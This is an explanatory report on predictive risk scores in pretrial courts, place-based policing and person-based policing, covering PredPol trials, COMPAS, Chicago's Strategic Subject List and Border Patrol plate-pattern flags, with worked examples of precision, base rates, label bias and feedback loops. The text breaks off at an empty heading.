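# Predictive risk scores in policing, military targeting and finance: accuracy, bias, secrecy and accountability

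## What is a risk score, and what makes one opaque?

A risk score is a number or rank that estimates how likely a person, place or object is to have some property or outcome. In the familiar case of credit scores, a lender ranks applicants by their chance of repaying and refuses those who score too low. Courts use scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss trial or be arrested again. Some police forces use them to rank streets or people. Unnamed Israeli officers have described to journalists a military system called Lavender that rates residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

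The software is often simpler than the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests. In American criminal justice it is mostly conventional statistics such as regression, according to the US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024). However complex the software is, a score depends on a series of choices people make about how to use old records to reach a decision about someone new.

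### From data to decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because its formula is public, with every point listed in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). American courts use the PSA after an arrest, when a judge must decide whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. It covers three outcomes, and the simplest is failure to appear in court.

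Developers begin by choosing a label, the recorded event that the model will predict. Here the label is failure to appear, defined as a missed hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or something similar. A defendant who misses a hearing but calls the clerk and gets a new date is not counted, and a court that issues warrants freely will record more failures than a lenient one.

Next come the input data. The PSA draws on nine facts about age, the current charge and the criminal record, and four of them count towards missed hearings. Race, job and address are not among the nine. Then the developers fit the model, which means comparing the inputs with the outcomes in past cases. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, put the number of cases behind the PSA at 1.5 million, from 300 US jurisdictions. The more strongly a fact goes with missed hearings,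 the more points it carries:

| Fact in the record | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more missed hearings in the past two years | 4 |
| A missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

The total runs from 0 to 7, and a second table converts it to a score from 1 to 6. A defendant with a pending charge (1 point), an old theft conviction (1 point) and one missed hearing last spring (2 points) has a total of 4, which converts to a score of 4. A second missed hearing last spring would raise the total to 6 and the score to 5.

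A threshold is the score that triggers an action. The PSA's clearest threshold is in its separate score for arrest for a new violent offence, which raises a "violence flag" at 4 points. A 20-year-old who faces a violent charge and has one earlier, nonviolent conviction scores 4 and is flagged, while a 21-year-old with the same charge and record scores 3 and is not. A judge who sees only the flag cannot tell how close the defendant was to the threshold.

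The PSA's formula produces only the score. Every court system that adopts the PSA must first write a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. A score of 4 could therefore lead to a text-message reminder in one county and regular visits to an officer in the next, and the judge may depart from either policy. The PSA is a decision-support system, in which software ranks or recommends and a human formally decides. Even a good estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss court doesn't show the judge whether jail, a reminder or a bus fare would help most. The judge's decision can also change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.

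A machine-learning model goes through the same steps and differs mainly in how it is fitted. One common method is gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions (any missed hearing in the past two years? younger than 23?) and gives each final group its own estimate. The first tree's estimates are crude, so the program builds a second tree to predict the first one's errors, a third to predict the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds, and then adds up the outputs. The finished model has no single number for the effect of a missed hearing, which might add a lot to the score of a young defendant with a pending charge and almost nothing to that of an older one. To find the effect, an analyst has to run cases through the model and compare the scores.

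Researchers have not settled whether more complex models are more accurate. The Department of Justice cites two contrasting findings about predicting missed court dates. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found that boosted trees performed substantially better than regression. Jongbin Jung and colleagues found in 2017 that simple rules could match random forests, another method that combines many trees.

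### What "90% accurate" can mean

Suppose a system screens 10,000 people for an outcome that 2% of them have (the base rate). It correctly classifies 90% of the people who have the outcome and 90% of those who do not.

| | Have the outcome | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags, here 980 of 9,800, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, here 20 of 200, also 10%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 180 of 1,160, or about 16%. Roughly five in six flagged people therefore do not have the outcome.

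The cause is the size of the two groups. A tenth of 9,800 people is far more than nine-tenths of 200. In general:

precision = (base rate × share caught) ÷ (base rate × share caught + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The same system would have a precision of 69% with a base rate of 20%, but below 2% with a base rate of 0.2%. A similar drop in the base rate has happened in practice. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the PSA, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the tool, so the thresholds for detention flag too many people.

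A vendor could truthfully advertise the system in the table as 90% accurate, even though only 16% of its flags are correct. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an especially poor guide when the outcome is rare. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate but would find none of the 200.

Real tools can have a precision in this range. The Department of Justice cites a California comparison of several pretrial tools. Among people with the highest possible score, police later arrested between a sixth and a quarter for a violent offence, depending on the tool. At least three-quarters of the top group had no such arrest, but the score may still be useful if violent arrests are much rarer among defendants in general.

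The table describes a single threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the 200 but also flag more of the 9,800. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the base rate, so the flag in the table can have an AUC of 0.90 (counting ties as half) and a precision of 16%.

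A score is calibrated if, among people given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. A calibrated score can still be useless. If 2% of 10,000 people have the outcome, a program that gives all of them a risk of 2% is calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5.

### Two problems with the data

All these measures treat the label as the truth, but for crime the label is a stand-in for offending. Police have records of arrests, but nobody has a full record of offences, so court tools predict arrest. An arrest depends on what a person did and on whether the police noticed.

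Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model that includes neighbourhood will then correctly rate this person as more likely to be arrested again, but it will be wrong about which of the two is more likely to offend.

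In models where an extra input has a simple linear effect, adding that input worsens predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, the input rises with the label and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, but they had to simulate the offences because no one can observe them. Any estimate of how often real tools meet the condition therefore rests on assumptions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attributes the fault in COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use, to the human decision to treat rearrest as a measure of reoffending.

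Arrest records can understate Black offenders' share of crime, the opposite of the expected error. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) covers about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Robberies led to an arrest in 36% of cases with a white offender and 19% with a Black offender. For murder the gap was small, at 73% and 67%. Much of the difference came from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults ended in arrest, and 89% of the offenders in these assaults were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% ended in arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar.

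A model fitted to such arrests would tend to understate robbery by Black offenders relative to white ones. Fogliato and colleagues note ample evidence of the opposite pattern for drug and traffic offences, with minorities at higher risk of arrest. Their own figures exclude crimes the police never learned of.

As a partial remedy, the Department of Justice suggests using charges or convictions as labels. This would reduce the effect of policing but add the effect of prosecutors' and courts' choices. Another partial remedy is to estimate how many crimes led to no arrest. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) does this for Harris County, Texas, by dividing arrests by arrest rates drawn from national surveys, so the estimates depend on the surveys' accuracy. If police make an arrest for one offence in twenty, five arrests suggest a hundred offences.

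The second problem is that earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. Courts don't know whether a jailed defendant would have missed a hearing, and banks don't know whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted. Himabindu Lakkaraju and four co-authors named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that courts and banks both face it. A test on their existing records therefore measures error only among people they released or approved.

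D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made small loans. When loan officers approved someone the software would have refused, repayment records showed which of them had been right. When they refused someone the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. If, for example, the officers refused 3,000 people and the software would have approved 600 of them, the lender could not tell whether all 600 would have repaid, or none. The lender sees its bad loans in its own accounts, but a wrong refusal harms the applicant and does not appear there.

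An experiment can narrow the gap. If officers see the software's advice in some randomly chosen cases and not in the rest, researchers can measure exactly how much the advice changes the quality of the officers' decisions. D'Amour credits this result to Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues. The same experiment gives only a best case and a worst case for how well the software would decide alone.

Finance, policing and war differ in the harm a wrong score can do and in how much anyone learns afterwards about whether it was wrong. Lenders mostly score people who have applied for something. An error denies the applicant a loan or loses the lender money, and within months or years the lender knows which approved borrowers repaid. Police and courts score suspects, defendants and places. An error can lead to a needless search, months in jail or a preventable crime. Police and courts learn about later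 arrests, but little about undetected crime or what the people they detained would have done. Armies score people, buildings and vehicles in enemy territory. A false positive can lead an army to kill a civilian, and a false negative can leave an attacker free. Often nobody establishes afterwards who was killed.

### Kinds of opacity

A risk score is opaque when outsiders, or even its users, cannot know how it was produced. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced opacity to three sources, each of which needs a different remedy.

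One kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy, which disclosure would remove. A company or government withholds the method, perhaps to keep it from competitors or to stop people gaming it. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS turns 137 questions into a score from 1 to 10 using a method owned by a company, Equivant.

Burrell's next source of opacity is a lack of technical knowledge. Most people cannot read program code or a regression table, so publishing these does little to help them unless an expert explains them. The PSA avoids this problem because calculating its scores takes only addition.

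The remaining source of opacity is the model's complexity. An expert with full access to hundreds of boosted trees can reproduce any score and still be unable to give a short, true reason for it. Developers can respond by building an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can read and check, or by adding a post-hoc explanation, a separate account made afterwards of why the complex model gave a certain output. That explanation may be wrong.

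Even when a risk score's formula is public, a defendant may not know how their score was produced. The Department of Justice warns that people may not know that a court used a tool or which facts went into it. Under the PSA, a missed hearing that a clerk entered by mistake adds two points, and the defendant can't object without seeing the entry.

Military systems are also opaque because they are classified. Burrell's scheme would count this as deliberate secrecy, but classification restricts disclosure more than trade secrecy does. A court can order a company to show its formula to a defendant's expert under a promise of confidentiality. Classification makes disclosure a crime and can hide the existence of a system, and a person on a target list has no hearing at which to request disclosure. If the model is also complex, even officers with clearance to use it may be unable to explain how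 it selected a particular person.

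## Does predicting where crime will happen work?

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime will occur so that police can patrol there. It grew out of hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on the few streets where crime clusters. Heavy patrol of these streets can reduce crime. In a Philadelphia experiment, new recruits patrolled 60 hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those areas had 23% fewer crimes than the control areas. Few forces can spare that many officers. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) argues for software on the grounds that a better choice of streets would prevent more crime with the same patrol time.

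### How PredPol ranks places

The best-known software of this kind came from PredPol, a company later renamed Geolitica. Its method comes from a model of earthquake aftershocks. Like an earthquake, a burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while, perhaps because success encourages the burglar to return.

In the version that Mohler and colleagues tested, the software divides the map into boxes of 150 by 150 metres, about a city block, and estimates a crime rate for each one:

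λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at time t. The background rate, μ, reflects how much crime the box had over the past year. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime, which happened at time tᵢ. On average, one crime sets off θ further crimes, and ω is how fast this effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day, or one every 20 days, and had one burglary two days ago. With θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, the boost from that burglary is 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.025 crimes a day. This raises the rate to about 0.075 crimes a day, 50% above the background rate. The boost halves about every seven days and has almost gone after a month.

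Nobody records which crimes set off which, so the software has to estimate that too. It starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to split each past crime between the two causes. A new burglary in this box today would count as about two-thirds background and one-third aftershock. The software then recalculates μ, θ and ω from those shares and repeats both steps until the values barely change. Each morning it ranks the boxes and marks the top 20 for the officers. It uses only the date, time, type and address of recorded crimes.

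### The trials in Los Angeles and Shreveport

Mohler and colleagues tested the software against police crime analysts in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and an analyst marked their boxes on maps that looked the same, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The officers, who did not know there were two kinds of map, were told to "get in the box" when they had time and to use their own judgement once there. The trial counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars over 510 test days.

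The researchers measured accuracy using maps that officers never saw, so that patrols would not affect the results. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the software's boxes and 2.1% inside the analyst's. The boxes covered 1.3% of the area. In two districts of Kent, in England, 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes fell inside the software's boxes, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst, who concentrated on places that known offenders frequented.

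The aftershock part of the formula may not explain much of this lead. In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes stayed in place from one day to the next, and 62% were still there a month later. The analyst followed the latest crimes and kept only 27% of boxes overnight. A plain map of the past year's crime would also have changed little from day to day, but the simple maps in the comparison used only three or seven days. Mohler and colleagues do cite earlier work on homicide in which a fuller model beat a map of long-standing hot spots. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) more broadly criticizes studies of predictive policing for each relying on a single forecasting method.

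Mohler and colleagues calculated the trial's most quoted result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, against no patrol. They compared each day's crime with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On software days, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, from a base of 58. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department catalogue of evaluations, instead presents the 7.4% as the software's gain over the analysts.

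On analyst days the estimated effect was about half as large as on software days, and it was statistically indistinguishable from both zero and the software-day effect. The gap between the two effects was 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7. The researchers also randomised only which maps officers received, not how many minutes they spent in the boxes. On a day with many crimes, officers answer more calls and have less time for the boxes, which could produce part of the correlation.

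Because the days were assigned at random, the crime counts can also be compared directly. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on software days and 8.9 on analyst days. These figures show no sign of a real difference, but one of the size the regression suggests could easily go undetected in numbers this small.

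Five of the seven researchers had a commercial interest in PredPol. George Mohler and P. Jeffrey Brantingham had co-founded the company, and three others sat on its board of advisers. The paper discloses these ties. The remaining two researchers worked for the police forces in the trial.

The other randomised trial tested a regression model that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built themselves with federal money. The model used past property crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated it for the research organisation RAND in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The model marked 400-by-400-foot blocks where it predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. From June to December 2012, police in three districts patrolled those blocks, while police in three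 matched districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for the patrols.

RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. But with only six districts, the trial had little chance of detecting a modest effect. The police also did not follow the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and patrol hours fell by almost two-thirds between August and September.

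In the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in two of the forecast districts was 35% lower than in their controls. Both districts had the same command, which picked its officers, gave them a dedicated sergeant and had them question neighbours after each crime, so nobody can tell whether the maps contributed. When RAND's team rode along with officers, some doubtful ones looked at newly issued maps and said they already knew where the hot spots were.

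### Why most of the boxes are empty

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the news organisation The Markup, examined 23,631 forecasts that the company made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted box and shift. For burglary, the hit rate was 0.1%. Patrols are unlikely to have lowered these rates by deterring offenders, because officials said they never used the forecasts to direct officers.

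This seems to contradict the Los Angeles result, but the two figures have different denominators. The Markup divided the hits by the number of boxes, which gives precision. Mohler and colleagues divided them by the number of crimes, which gives the share caught. Their test in Southwest allows a rough calculation of both, because the software and the analyst each placed about 4,680 boxes (20 boxes, two shifts a day, 117 days):

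| Who chose the boxes | Share of crimes caught | Crimes caught per 1,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random placement) | 1.0% | 2 |
| Analyst | 2.1% | 4 |
| Software | 4.7% | 10 |

In a test where the software beat the method it was compared with by more than two to one, about 99% of the boxes it picked still had no burglary or car theft. The base rate is low because each box covers only one city block for 12 hours, and almost every block has neither crime in almost every shift.

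Plainfield, a town of 54,000 people, received about 80 forecasts a day and never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in one day. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that the company had warned her department the software might not work well where crime was low. The Markup had no other map of Plainfield to compare, so its figure doesn't show whether an analyst would have done better. But an officer there would have had to watch more than 230 boxes, each for a whole shift, to be in the right place once.

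Sending police to a wrongly predicted location wastes patrol time and can do harm. David Weisburd, a criminologist who reviewed an early paper by two of PredPol's founders, told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

Even a correct forecast seldom leads to an arrest. Officers in the Los Angeles trial spent about half an hour a day in each forecast area, so they would usually have missed the crime. Mohler and colleagues expect patrols to work by deterring would-be thieves who see the police car. The Markup asked the Plainfield police and 37 other departments whether any arrest had resulted directly from a forecast, and none could name one. That is a poor result if the software is meant to catch offenders, but it doesn't show that patrols failed to deter crime, because a deterred crime produces no arrest.

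If patrols deter crime, crime should instead fall where patrols increase. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) tried to check this for car theft and theft from cars, the crimes the city was then using PredPol to predict. Recorded patrol time in the boxes rose by 41% between 2017 and 2018, and vehicle crime fell by 3%.

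But the department had two systems for recording patrol time, and their figures differed widely. The first showed 3,877 hours for the Devonshire area in a year, and the second showed 901. The figures for Harbor were 9 and 373. The first system depended on codes that officers typed in and could forget to close. The second tracked vehicles automatically, and some of its zones appeared to include police buildings. The inspector general took the analysis no further and warned against strong conclusions. By then, Los Angeles had used PredPol for more than seven years. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the police commission's president asked the inspector general in October 2019 to keep monitoring the programme.

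### When patrols produce the data

Officers find some crimes only because they are there to see them. The software then uses records of those crimes to make its next forecast. This can create a feedback loop, in which acting on a prediction produces data that seem to confirm it.

Suppose an officer finds a crime on 20% of days spent in neighbourhood A and on 15% of days in neighbourhood B. The police have 100 patrol days a year and divide them according to the crimes they found the year before.

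1. In the first year they split the days evenly. They find 10 crimes in A and 7.5 in B on average, so A has 57% of the recorded crime. This is correct.
2. In the second year A gets 57 days and B gets 43. Officers now find about 11.4 crimes in A and 6.4 in B, and A's share rises to 64%, although nobody's behaviour has changed.
3. In the third year A gets 64 days, and the gap widens again. By the tenth year A gets 93 of the 100 days.

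If the two neighbourhoods had equal crime rates, a gap that arose by chance would not grow on average, but nothing would correct it. Real software can be more extreme than the example. It marks only the top boxes, so a small lead can attract all the directed patrols. A brief rise in crime or one bad forecast may be enough to start the process, according to *FairSense* (2025).

Ensign and colleagues analysed such loops in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They modelled the process as an urn in which balls of two colours represent two neighbourhoods. The colour drawn determines where the officer goes, and a crime found there adds a ball of that colour. They also proposed corrections. In the example above, dividing the crimes found by the days on patrol would recover the true rates of 20% and 15%.

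The strength of the feedback loop depends on who reports the crime. Victims of burglary and car theft often call the police whether or not a patrol is near, while drug offences mostly come to light when officers look for them. In the best-known study of the problem, from 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran drug crime records from Oakland, California, through PredPol's published algorithm. According to The Markup's 2021 account, the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show similar rates of drug use across races. The study is good evidence about forecasts of drug crime but weaker evidence about the burglary and vehicle crime forecasts that Los Angeles used.

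Victims' reports also have gaps. In a simulation of Bogotá, districts where victims seldom called the police received too few predicted hot spots, whatever their real crime rate (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*).

In 2018, Brantingham, Mohler and a colleague looked for racial bias in the Los Angeles trial. Police made more arrests in the software's boxes, apparently because crime was higher there. The share of minority people among those arrested did not differ significantly between software days and analyst days. This evidence came from real patrols and arrests, not a simulation. But two of the authors were again PredPol founders, and the finding shows only that the software was no worse than analysts, who may also have been biased. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. It switched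 between software and analyst maps from day to day within the same divisions, so any distortion of the crime records would have affected both.

Semsar and colleagues tested PredPol's method and two ordinary hot-spot maps in the same feedback loop, using a simulation of Baltimore based on the city's real crime records. The maps showed where past crimes were most concentrated, one using the past month's records and the other at least a year's. Each day for 300 days, the researchers assigned 40 or 400 simulated officers to neighbourhoods. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and two had a 75% chance. In half of the eight settings, victims also reported 40% of crimes. Only crimes that were detected or reported counted towards the next day's forecast.

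PredPol's method detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. But patrols became more unequal across individual neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the longer one. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate in six settings. The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes were included. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods with aggravated assaults alone, and towards White ones in most settings with all crimes.

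So a force that drops the software and returns to hot-spot maps still has the same feedback loop. The simulation cannot show which method would prevent more crime, because it assumes that patrols deter nobody. It also treats recorded crime as all crime and assumes the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood.

The Markup and the news site Gizmodo found PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server and in 2021 analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 US cities and counties. In 20 of the 38 places, most White residents lived in areas with fewer forecasts than the median area, or none. The same was true of Black residents in four places and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 places, low-income households were over-represented in the most heavily targeted areas.

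These comparisons show who lived in the areas where crime was forecast, but not how closely the forecasts matched real differences in crime. Differences in who reports crime may explain some of the pattern, since a federal survey found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to call the police. The forecasts' effect on policing is even less clear. In the 11 places that released arrest records, arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day.

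A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the company's algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. A modified version narrowed the gaps but predicted less accurately. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates." That reason assumes patrol is a service to residents, while the argument for the change assumes it is a burden. Definitions of fairness can also conflict mathematically.

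### Forecasts in 2026

PredPol no longer exists as a separate product. Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020, and some US cities have banned predictive policing. In 2023 PredPol's maker, Geolitica, prepared to close, and SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter) hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol-management product called Resource Router. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. But it had owned another forecasting company, HunchLab, since 2018. Semsar and colleagues report that Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since about 2018. It is unclear how many other forces use place-based forecasts in 2026.

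Reviewers have reached mixed verdicts. George Mason University's Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP) rates policing studies by rigour and result. In *Micro Places*, it rates the Los Angeles trial "very rigorous" and "effective". It rates the Shreveport study "rigorous", with "no evidence of an effect". The "effective" rating is generous if it means that the software prevented more crime than analysts did, which the trial did not establish.

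In July 2026 the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* described the most disciplined and transparent forms of predictive policing as a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. The think tank found more mixed results for other applications and urged police to confirm that their tools work. Evidence for hot-spot patrols does not automatically apply to the software, though, because police can plan such patrols with an ordinary crime map. The software justifies its cost only if it identifies better places to patrol than police would find with that map.

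Forecasts can also guide responses other than police patrols. Newark, New Jersey, used a method called risk terrain modelling, which compares crime with land use, and found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A local housing organisation then used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

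## How are individuals scored by police, border agencies and courts, and how accurate are the scores?

Person-based prediction scores individuals instead of streets, so a false positive affects one person, who may face a search, a police visit or weeks in jail. Four American systems differ widely in how they calculate these scores and in what actions the scores trigger.

| System | People covered | Inputs | Output | What a high result can lead to |
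|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Defendants, prisoners, people on probation | Criminal record, age, questionnaire answers | Scores from 1 to 10 | Detention, closer supervision, a harsher sentence |
| Public Safety Assessment | Defendants awaiting trial | Nine facts with published points | Two scores from 1 to 6 and a violence flag | Conditions of release set by local policy |
| Strategic Subject List (Chicago, ended 2019) | People with arrest records | Arrests, shootings, links to victims | A rank, later a score from 0 to 500 | A warning visit, police attention |
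| Border Patrol programme | Drivers on US roads | Licence-plate records | A flag for an agent to inspect | A traffic stop and search |

### What the four systems do

COMPAS is a set of scales, the best known of which estimate the risk of general and violent reoffending. Staff answer its 137 questions using the person's file and an interview. Its owner, Equivant, said in 2018 that most of the questions assess needs such as treatment or housing, and that the general risk scale uses only six inputs. The company has published the inputs to the violent scale, which are age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking conditions, and problems with work and schooling. It keeps the exact weights secret.

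A COMPAS score ranks a person from 1 to 10 against a reference group. An 8 means that the person's raw total falls in the eighth tenth of that group, not that the person poses an 80% risk. The same answers could produce a 7 against one reference group and an 8 against another. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. No score triggers a fixed action. Some courts consult COMPAS before trial and others at sentencing. Wisconsin's highest court allowed its use at sentencing, with warnings, in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

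All of the PSA's weights are public. Besides the score for missed hearings and the violence flag, it gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of any new arrest before trial.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List tried to identify people likely to be involved in gun violence, as victims or shooters. The version that police piloted in 2013 had 426 names and ranked people largely by their links to murder victims. People ranked higher if police had once arrested them with someone who was later murdered, or with a person who had been arrested with that victim. A later version scored almost 400,000 people from 0 to 500, using facts such as age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence and the number of times a person had been shot. An officer might visit a high-ranked person at home, sometimes with a social worker, to warn them about the consequences of further violence and offer help. Being shot raised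 a person's score, and police could treat a high score as a reason to protect someone or to suspect them.

The Border Patrol programme is the least documented of the four. Tau and Burke (2025) describe it in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation based on court files, public records and interviews with eight anonymous former officials. Cameras, many of them hidden in roadside barrels, photograph number plates. Software reads each plate and records where it was seen, building what the agency calls a "pattern of life" for the vehicle. An algorithm flags vehicles by where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Reasons for suspicion have included a quick trip to the border region, the use of back roads and a rental car. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick trip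 or an odd route.

A person then inspects the flag and may pass a tip to local police, who look for a traffic offence that justifies a stop. Officers call this a "wall" or "whisper" stop because it hides the tip from the driver. In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the Mexican border, stayed overnight and went to a business meeting with a colleague. Sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, Texas, stopped him, held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the stated traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The verdict did not settle whether the Border Patrol's algorithm works or is lawful.

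404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (2026) revealed that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams now analyse financial activity as well as driving patterns, and that local police act on their tips by stopping people whom nobody suspects of a particular crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* summarises the main example, in which an analyst looked in May at the finances and criminal history of Kyle William Olson, a driver in Montana, and alerted the highway patrol. A sergeant stopped Olson for an obstructed number plate, and prosecutors later charged him with drunk or drugged driving and with intent to distribute marijuana found in the vehicle. The agency would not say which financial records it uses or whether it gets warrants for them. It is also unclear how much of the selection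 is automated, because the published account of this case describes an analyst searching databases.

### How often the scores are right

COMPAS has the longest record of testing. Tim Brennan, William Dieterich and Beate Ehret, who worked for the company that developed it, reported AUCs from 0.66 to 0.80 across groups and outcomes in *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the COMPAS Risk and Needs Assessment System* (2009). Later tests by outside researchers in Broward County, Florida, found AUCs of about 0.70. An AUC of 0.70 means that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the score ranks them in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

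The PSA is about as accurate and uses far less information. Matthew DeMichele and colleagues (2020) tested it on defendants in Kentucky and found AUCs of roughly 0.65 for the three outcomes it predicts.

Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood, the RAND researchers who had also studied Shreveport's forecasts, evaluated Chicago's pilot. Their *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016) reports that 405 people were victims of homicide in the year after the list came out, and three of them were on it. More than 99% of the victims were therefore not on the list, and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed that year. This is partly because murder is rare, with about one in 6,700 Chicagoans killed that year, and partly because a list of 426 names could hardly have included most of the victims. Three deaths among 426 people is still about 47 times the city's average rate, so the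 people on the list probably were at higher risk, though three deaths are too few for a firm estimate.

Saunders and colleagues matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it and found no difference in how often they were shot or killed. The listed people were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because some officers used the list to look for suspects after a crime. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, so the pilot is a poor test of what the predictions could have achieved with a well-planned programme of help. Chicago stopped using the scores in 2019.

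No measurement exists of the Border Patrol programme's accuracy. One former agent told Tau and Burke that contraband was found in 85% of stops once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car told him that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens."

These three statements may describe different kinds of stop, but the base rate of contraband makes it hard to believe that the algorithm alone achieves the highest figure. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 carries contraband and the system flags 90% of those. If it also flags 1% of innocent vehicles, about 8% of its flags are correct, which roughly matches the deputy's remark. To reach 85%, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent vehicle in 6,300. An experienced agent who discards most of the flags might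 reach that rate. The true base rate and the number of drivers police have stopped and released are both unknown.

### Can untrained people do as well?

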